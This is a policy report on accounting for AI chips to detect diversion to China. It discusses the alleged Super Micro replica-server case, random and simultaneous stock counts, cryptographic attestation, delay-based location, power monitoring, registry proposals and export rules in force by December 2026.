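False readings are somewhat harder to hide in a power grid than in a chip account, because they must also satisfy Kirchhoff's voltage law, which determines how power divides between parallel lines. No physical law determines whether a chip goes to a cloud provider directly or through a server maker, so someone falsifying chip records has more freedom.

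Grid operators can prevent an attacker from passing off a false state by securing just enough meters to determine the whole state, because any false state would then conflict with a secured reading. For chips, independent checks on stocks, production, scrap and exports would reveal that some were missing, even if every record of a transfer inside the account were false. Finding out who lost them would still require accurate transfer records.

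### The Super Micro servers

The prosecution of three people linked to Super Micro, the American server maker, involves a false stock much like the reseller's. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company they call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

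The sales to Company-1 were real. Super Micro shipped the servers and Company-1 received them, so comparing their records would have shown nothing wrong. According to prosecutors, the falsehoods concerned who would use the servers and whether Company-1 still had them:

| Check | Alleged false evidence |
|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of orders | Records naming Company-1 as the final user |
| Super Micro's review of where the servers would run | Leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space |
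| Super Micro's stock count, August 2025 | Non-working replicas of servers that were already in China |
| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Some of the same replicas, and false statements to an officer |

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, putting shipments on hold and starting audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that two of the defendants worked to lift the holds, and that one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

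The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in the August count, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say an auditor who should have been on site was being entertained elsewhere at the front company's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

A stock count is supposed to be an independent check on the books. Here the inspectors allegedly counted replica servers as real ones, so the count confirmed the books without testing them. Checking serial numbers would not have helped if the inspectors read them from labels, because the replicas had labels too.

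An ordinary node balance could have shown a large gap even if the auditors counted every replica as real, provided they meant to find everything delivered so far. At eight chips each, 2,107 servers hold about 16,900 chips, whereas Epoch AI counts about 80,000 in this case, enough for 10,000 servers. But Company-1 may have bought many of those chips after August, or the audit may have covered only some orders.

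It is less clear that the December inspection missed the replicas. The Department of Justice says only that displaying them was an attempt to pass the inspection, and surveillance cameras had recorded people preparing them. Prosecutors filed charges three months later.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

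Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed the Taiwan office, has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did or confirm every figure in the indictment.

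Paperwork checks do stop some sales. In a separate case described in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), the defendants allegedly used false documents to order 750 servers for $170 million. The order fell through because of one company's compliance controls.

### Which physical checks are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready the main alternatives were. A check rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

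| Check | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Cryptographic identity | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |

The checks that are ready either need people on site or give only rough answers. Remote and more precise checks still need development, particularly to work against an opponent with a government's resources.

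### Random stock counts

Suppose 5% of the declared chips are absent. Each random check then has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95.1%

If 5% of the chips are absent, 59 random checks give an inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. For a large stock, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total, so 59 work as well for a cloud with 267,000 chips as for one with 20,000. If only 1% were absent, the inspector would need 299 checks.

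An inspector can detect a large diversion with very few checks. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China. If those 74 were absent from their declared site and nobody had replaced them, an inspector who asked to see four of the 130 at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

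This arithmetic assumes that the inspector, not the owner, chooses the chips from a complete list, and that the inspector can tell a real chip from a replica. An inspector who recognises a replica only half the time needs 119 checks instead of 59, and one who recognises it one time in ten needs 598. If the inspector never recognises replicas, no number of checks will reveal the problem.

In the August audit, the auditors counted 2,107 servers from the outside. They would have learned much more by switching on 59 servers chosen at random, the same number as in the example, and running a short test on each.

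### Simultaneous counts

The other assumption is that stock can't move between counts. Suppose a company declares 6,000 chips in each of two warehouses but owns only 6,000 in total. If an inspector visits the first warehouse on Monday and the second on Thursday, the company can move the chips by lorry in between, and both counts will match its declaration. Two inspectors counting both warehouses at the same time would find 6,000 chips missing.

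Counting every site at once takes a large staff and is harder when the sites belong to different companies, because one reseller can borrow chips from another for a day. The US Bureau of Industry and Security may get more people for such work. Gerut writes that the administration wants to double export-control staff to 1,077 in fiscal 2027.

Inspectors can get much of the same benefit by preventing chips from being moved. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and perimeter controls at declared data centres if routine inspections would be too infrequent to catch chips leaving. They also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of buildings, where individuals and companies could still own them. Honest owners would lose some privacy or convenience under either measure, and neither would cover an undeclared warehouse.

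A third way is to read each chip's identity at every visit. The same 6,000 chips would then appear on both lists, even if the visits were days apart.

### Cryptographic identity checks

Labels are an unreliable way to identify chips, but each modern AI chip contains a better identifier, a unique cryptographic key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes attestation, in which a chip uses this key to confirm its identity.

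In rough outline, the inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its private key to sign the number, and the inspector tests the signature against the matching public key in the manufacturer's records. An old signature won't pass because the number is different each time. A replica can't produce the signature because it doesn't have the private key.

Attestation would have exposed the alleged Super Micro replicas, but only if the inspectors had insisted on connecting them to power. A server can't attest while sealed in a crate, and unpacking and starting thousands of stored servers is slow. Running attestation on a random sample would solve most of that problem.

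The inspector also has to be sure that the signature comes from the machine in the room. If the machine has a network connection, a genuine chip in another country could supply the signature, so the inspector should cut the connection first or measure how long the reply takes.

The most serious weakness is that someone could extract a chip's private key and use it to make another device pass as that chip. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how well the key was protected, and that existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a secure area inside ordinary processors, in which researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities. An ordinary smuggler may be unable to extract a key, so the check could be good enough for export control long before it is good enough for a treaty.

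One possible improvement is a separate secure processor, sealed with the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. A second option is to identify each chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves behind. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) is an example of this research, but Ansari thinks such physical fingerprints need more work on both security and feasibility.

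### Location by signal delay

Attestation can also help locate a chip remotely. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the random number over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a correct answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there.

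A slow answer is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or it may be nearby on a congested network. The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can appear farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer unless somebody has stolen its key.

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the method can typically identify only the country a chip is in, although a landmark very close to the chip can make it far more precise. Country-level location is often enough for export control, but it would not reveal that a reseller had moved 4,000 chips from its warehouse to an undeclared site in the next town.

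The method is fairly close to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which uses delays between chips and Nvidia's servers. A firmware update could add such a check to chips, and a bill before the US Congress would require the check for exports. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

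Stored chips are the main obstacle. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, so a landmark would have received no reply from them, just as it would receive none from the racks that Amazon keeps in warehouses for lack of power. An auditor could visit chips that haven't replied for a long time. But if a fifth of all computing power is on its way to buyers at any moment, as in the earlier example of a one-quarter delay, the auditor would have a great many chips to visit.

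### Electricity use

Power figures are a useful cross-check because they come from a different company. A cloud provider can falsify its own chip records, but the utility measures electricity use with its own meter.

CoreWeave's figures for the end of 2024 imply about 1.44 kilowatts of power capacity per chip. At that rate, the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would need about 115 megawatts if they were all running. A company that claimed to be using them could not easily explain a small electricity bill, whatever its leases showed. If it claimed they were in storage, a small bill would not show whether it still had them.

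Measuring power use is a poor way to detect small losses of chips. The cloud with 267,000 chips would need about 384 megawatts, and 4,000 missing chips would lower that by less than 6 megawatts, or 1.5%. A data centre's load can easily vary by more than that from one hour to the next.

Ansari points out that a high power reading alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Classifiers that also use data on networks and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre was cooperating, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the work.

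Electricity use can also point to chips missing from every list. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Other industries use that much too, so the proposal suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre.

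Smaller sites are much harder to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden group of chips within two years. It assumes that each group has a connection of 1 gigabit per second and that the inspector knows how many chips are in a group. These are some of its results:

| Size of training run, operations | Chips in each group | Inspections a year if no visit misses | Inspections a year if half miss |
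|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 16 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,048 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10²⁷ | 16 | 267 | 534 |
| 10²⁷ | 2,048 | 77 | 153 |

The largest figure is well above the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. Bigger training runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and the inspector has to find only one.

In three of these rows, the number of inspections doubles if inspectors miss a hidden site on half their visits to it. In the second row it rises more than fourfold, which fits a run that needs only one hidden site. An inspector who never misses has a 95% chance of finding that site after visiting 95% of the candidate buildings once, while one who misses it half the time has only a 94% chance after visiting every building four times.

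## Who would have to report what, and which rules exist?

Inspectors can compare a warehouse with a declaration only if somebody has to make one. The node balance itself shows which declarations the auditor needs:

| Report | Who files it | Contents | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The firm that runs the final test | Serial number, model and date for each working chip | The designer and the memory makers |
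| Transfer | Sender and receiver, separately | Serial numbers, dates, addresses and the other party's name | The other party |
| Stock | Every holder, for the same date | Serial numbers at each site | An inspector |
| Retirement | The holder | Serial numbers and where the chips went | The facility that destroys them |
| Cloud use | The cloud | Chip-hours for each customer, including sublets | The customer and the electricity meter |

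Both senders and recipients would have to report each transfer. Collecting reports only from senders would save money, but the registry would then list every chip at its invoice address, even if someone had smuggled it elsewhere.

With two reports, the registry can also keep a list of chips in transit. Suppose the sender reports on the day of dispatch and the receiver has 30 days to confirm. If the receiver hasn't confirmed a chip by day 31, the auditor can ask for an explanation without waiting for the next stock count.

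### Starting the count at TSMC

A registry of new chips would leave out the roughly 20 million that designers had shipped by late 2025. Asking the owners to report them would mean approaching thousands of companies, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to answer.

TSMC's production records should show how many chips of each model it finished and when, which could supply a starting total without help from the chips' owners. TSMC also tests its products, so nobody would have to rely on the guesses about yields that make outside estimates so vague. Many chips carry an electronic identifier that records which wafer the die came from and where on the wafer it was. An inspector could read that identifier in a data centre and look it up in TSMC's records.

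Suppose the records show a million chips of one model, owners declare 930,000, and recyclers can document another 30,000. That leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. TSMC's files would list only the designer that ordered them, so the auditor would next need sales records from the designer, and then from the server makers.

TSMC's records also exclude chips made by SMIC in China and by Samsung, and where another firm did the packaging, they may cover only the die. TSMC can be wrong about its customer too. Its total would have included the roughly 2.9 million dies that ended up with Huawei, but would have listed them under Sophgo's name.

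TSMC would probably resist handing over the files. When the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for supply data in 2021, TSMC replied without disclosing information about specific customers.

### Registry proposals

Three of the fuller proposals, written in 2024 and 2025, differ mainly in who would hold the data and how small a holding would count:

| Proposal | Who reports | Who holds the data | Size threshold | Audits |
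|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Companies, to their own government | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; a registry for state-of-the-art chips | Random checks of chips, and inspections compared with usage reports |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Firms from component makers to buyers | A global registry | Cites 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster | Supply-chain audits and reviews of computing logs |
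| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Participating states | A new international body | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Inspections of declared sites |

At 8-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 51,000 H100s, over 3,000 times the threshold in the last row. A high threshold makes sense for deciding who needs a licence to train a large model, but in a chip account it lets chips leave unreported. Even with a 16-chip threshold on transfers, a reseller could move 4,000 chips out of the account in 267 lots of 15 or fewer. It would be safer to require reports of every transfer and exempt small holders only from regular stock counts.

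A national regulator can fine a company that files late, but it has records of only one end of an export. An international registry would have records of both ends if both states handed over their data. As a simpler compromise, national registries could exchange only their records of cross-border transfers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes introducing chip controls in stages, starting with unique identifiers and a registry, then adding a documented chain of custody and random audits, and later building features into the chips. For cloud use, it describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so this method could check a cloud provider's entry for idle chips without exposing its customers' work.

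Two 2026 proposals described earlier focus on particular entries. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication to a monitored facility, which covers production and transfers. Krawec's hardware inventory reports would supply the stocks.

### What the law provides in December 2026

Existing rules require some of this information, mostly about exports. None was written to make an account balance.

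**Cloud use.** The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption. It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, foundries and exporters must check who owns their customers. The rule exempts retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems.

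Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them crossing the threshold. In a month, those 7,000 chips could in principle supply the 5.0 million chip-hours of the earlier training example, although training one model across separate sites is harder.

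The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

**Transfers.** The same rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Shipments to buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, files reports. Those reports could supply one side of a mirror comparison, but the auditor would still need matching reports from the buyers.

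A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 limits a product's shipments to China and Macau under the new licences to 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. If a designer has shipped a million chips to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If 100,000 of the million were really going abroad, the correct limit would be 450,000, so enforcing the rule requires checking that the chips sold for American use stayed in the United States.

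The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally rescinds, would have required even more counting. Its standard allowance for each country was 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

**Production.** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, addresses the weakness that Sophgo exposed. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved its designer. According to BIS (2026), companies must apply to join the approved list. The November rule gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways around the presumption. These rules make it harder to order chips under a false name, but they don't create a list of every finished chip.

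**Stocks.** The Chip Security Act could lead to a rule requiring inventories of exported chips, but Congress has not passed it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department to mandate a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of enactment. The options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and location checks by signal. The department could choose signals alone, which would not count chips in storage.

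Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The objection is sound, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to set out replicas.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing.

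*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. The Senate Banking Committee's chair backed them on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) called this the last approval needed and expected the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of passing, though negotiators can still change it.

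Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The rule does not cover chips that arrive to stay. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that he wants Washington to name the importers so that Malaysia can enter them in its registry and watch for re-exports. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) adds that officials were struggling to enforce the new US rules without proper customer records.

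The American list would help, but a registry copied from it would always match it. Malaysia would learn more by first asking importers to declare their chips and then comparing their declarations with the list. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) puts the number of approved data-centre projects at 117, which is a manageable group to start with.

Together, the American and Malaysian rules fill the account like this:

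| Entry | What the rules provide | What is still empty |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Checks on who designs advanced chips | A list of finished chips by serial number |
| Chips sent | US export licences and exporters' reports; Malaysian permits | Most domestic sales |
| Chips received | Nothing systematic | Receivers' reports |
| Stocks | Possibly inventories abroad, under the Chip Security Act | Regular counts of all holders |
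| Retirement | Nothing | The whole entry |
| Cloud use | Licences for large-scale service to Chinese and certain other companies | Smaller rentals, other customers and chip-hours |

### Chemical declarations that disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already requires both the exporting and the importing country to report trade in listed chemicals. Its 193 member states declare how much of each chemical they produced, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by trading partner. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

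The OPCW ignores small differences between the exports one state declares and the imports another declares. It asks about a difference only if it exceeds 30 tonnes for phosgene and other industrial chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's third list, or 1 tonne for most of the second list, which includes an ingredient of mustard gas. If one state declares exports of 200 tonnes of phosgene and the other declares imports of 165, the OPCW asks both about the 35-tonne difference. If the importer declares 175, the difference is 25 tonnes and the OPCW doesn't ask.

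The OPCW has found such mismatches year after year. Many have ordinary causes, such as an importer that didn't know it had to report, a shipment that left in one year and arrived in the next, or two states that treat diluted mixtures differently. Customs officers also had trouble identifying the chemicals. In 2017 many of the chemicals got their own international customs codes, which AI chips still lack.

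The design of the reports makes the mismatches hard to resolve. States have 90 days after the end of the year to declare, so nearly 15 months can pass before anyone reports a January shipment. The declarations are also national totals, so the OPCW can't see which delivery is missing and has to ask two governments to search their companies' files. Chip reports that listed serial numbers and were filed within 30 days would avoid both problems, though a reluctant government could still leave questions unanswered.

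### Opioid shipments that few people examined

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had much better data. Manufacturers and distributors of opioid painkillers must report each sale and purchase at least quarterly and their stocks at the end of each year, which provides most of the data needed for a node balance.

The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher went to court to obtain the records. The Post's analysis, published in 2019, covered nearly 380 million transactions and showed that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012. Congressional investigators found that one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, had received nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years, or about 31 pills a day for every resident.

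The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had not used its data effectively to detect diversion. Distributors also have to report suspicious orders, but the national database contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Many other reports went to field offices and stayed there.

A node balance might have shown nothing wrong in Kermit, because the distributor shipped the pills, the pharmacy received them and patients collected them. The warning sign was the number of pills relative to the town's population. A chip registry would need a similar test, such as comparing a company's chip purchases with the electricity available to its data centres. It would also need staff assigned to run the test and a deadline for acting on the result.

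### Secrecy and cost

Companies would object that transfer reports reveal their customers and expansion plans. The reports could leave out prices, which the balance doesn't use, and the registry could keep names from competitors. Since 2018, the DEA has let drug distributors look up how many other companies recently sold a drug to a prospective customer, without showing which companies they were. A chip seller could likewise learn that a small reseller had bought from six suppliers that quarter.

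This protects companies from one another but not from the government that runs the registry, or from anyone who breaks into it. A foreign cloud company may reasonably not want Washington to have a list of its chips and their addresses. National registries that exchange only cross-border records would limit the exposure but would leave each government to audit its own companies.

The paperwork should be affordable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each chip changes hands four times and both sides report each transfer, that makes about 47 million records a year, compared with an average of 54 million transactions a year in the opioid data. At an assumed $1 per record, the eight records for a $30,000 chip would add less than 0.03% to its price.

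Fixed reporting costs would be higher per chip for small firms. A $50,000 reporting system would cost 19 cents per chip for a cloud provider with 267,000 chips and $100 per chip for a reseller with 500. A public web form would remove most of that difference. Governments could also reward firms that report. Cotton (2025), a US senator, suggested priority customs clearance in Malaysia for chips with anti-diversion features, and chips with complete transfer records could receive the same treatment.

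Full physical counts are more expensive. If one person can check 60 chips an hour, counting 267,000 chips takes 4,450 hours and costs about $220,000 at $50 an hour. That is a tiny fraction of the chips' $8 billion value, but opening working servers would also interrupt customers. Checking a random sample avoids most of this expense.

### Unregistered chips and absent states

A registry could create a black market by making unregistered chips more valuable to people who want to hide. Conservation limits how that market could grow. If every new chip enters the registry at its final test, unregistered chips can come only from older stock, factories outside the system, or registered owners who let chips disappear. In the last case, the owner listed in the registry has to explain the loss. Older chips are a bigger problem at first, but they wear out and become less competitive. Manufacturers could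 also refuse to repair unregistered chips or update their software, although this would also punish innocent second-hand buyers.

Some states would refuse to report, but exporters elsewhere could still declare what they sent them, and supply is unusually concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The paper proposes that only states that accept safeguards be allowed to import the best chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention has applied similar pressure since 2000 by banning its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

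The pressure works less well on a country that makes its own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that domestic production accounts for about half of the computing capacity inside China and legal imports for a quarter. Foreign suppliers' reports would therefore miss most of that capacity even if they were perfect. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls. That may persuade Malaysia or Thailand to keep better records, but China already faces most of those measures.

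### Better algorithms

The last objection is that chip counts will matter less as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a training run that needs 7,000 H100s for a month today would need 875 for a month two years from now. A few months later, it would need fewer than the US rule's threshold of 760 chips.

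*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel revise thresholds regularly. The panel would lower them when tests showed that a model had matched earlier models' abilities with less compute, and would leave a safety margin because such tests are imprecise. Regulators would need the power to act quickly. The European Commission, for example, can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

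Revising a threshold is easy, but the audit also has to become more precise. To detect one missing cluster from a world total, auditors would need a standard error of at most about 265 chips, down from about 2,100, while the stock being counted would probably have grown. A count would still show which companies and countries had the most computing power, which matters because they can use the better algorithms too. It would be much less useful for ruling out one small, dangerous project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* concedes that large algorithmic improvements would make its case for controlling chips much weaker.
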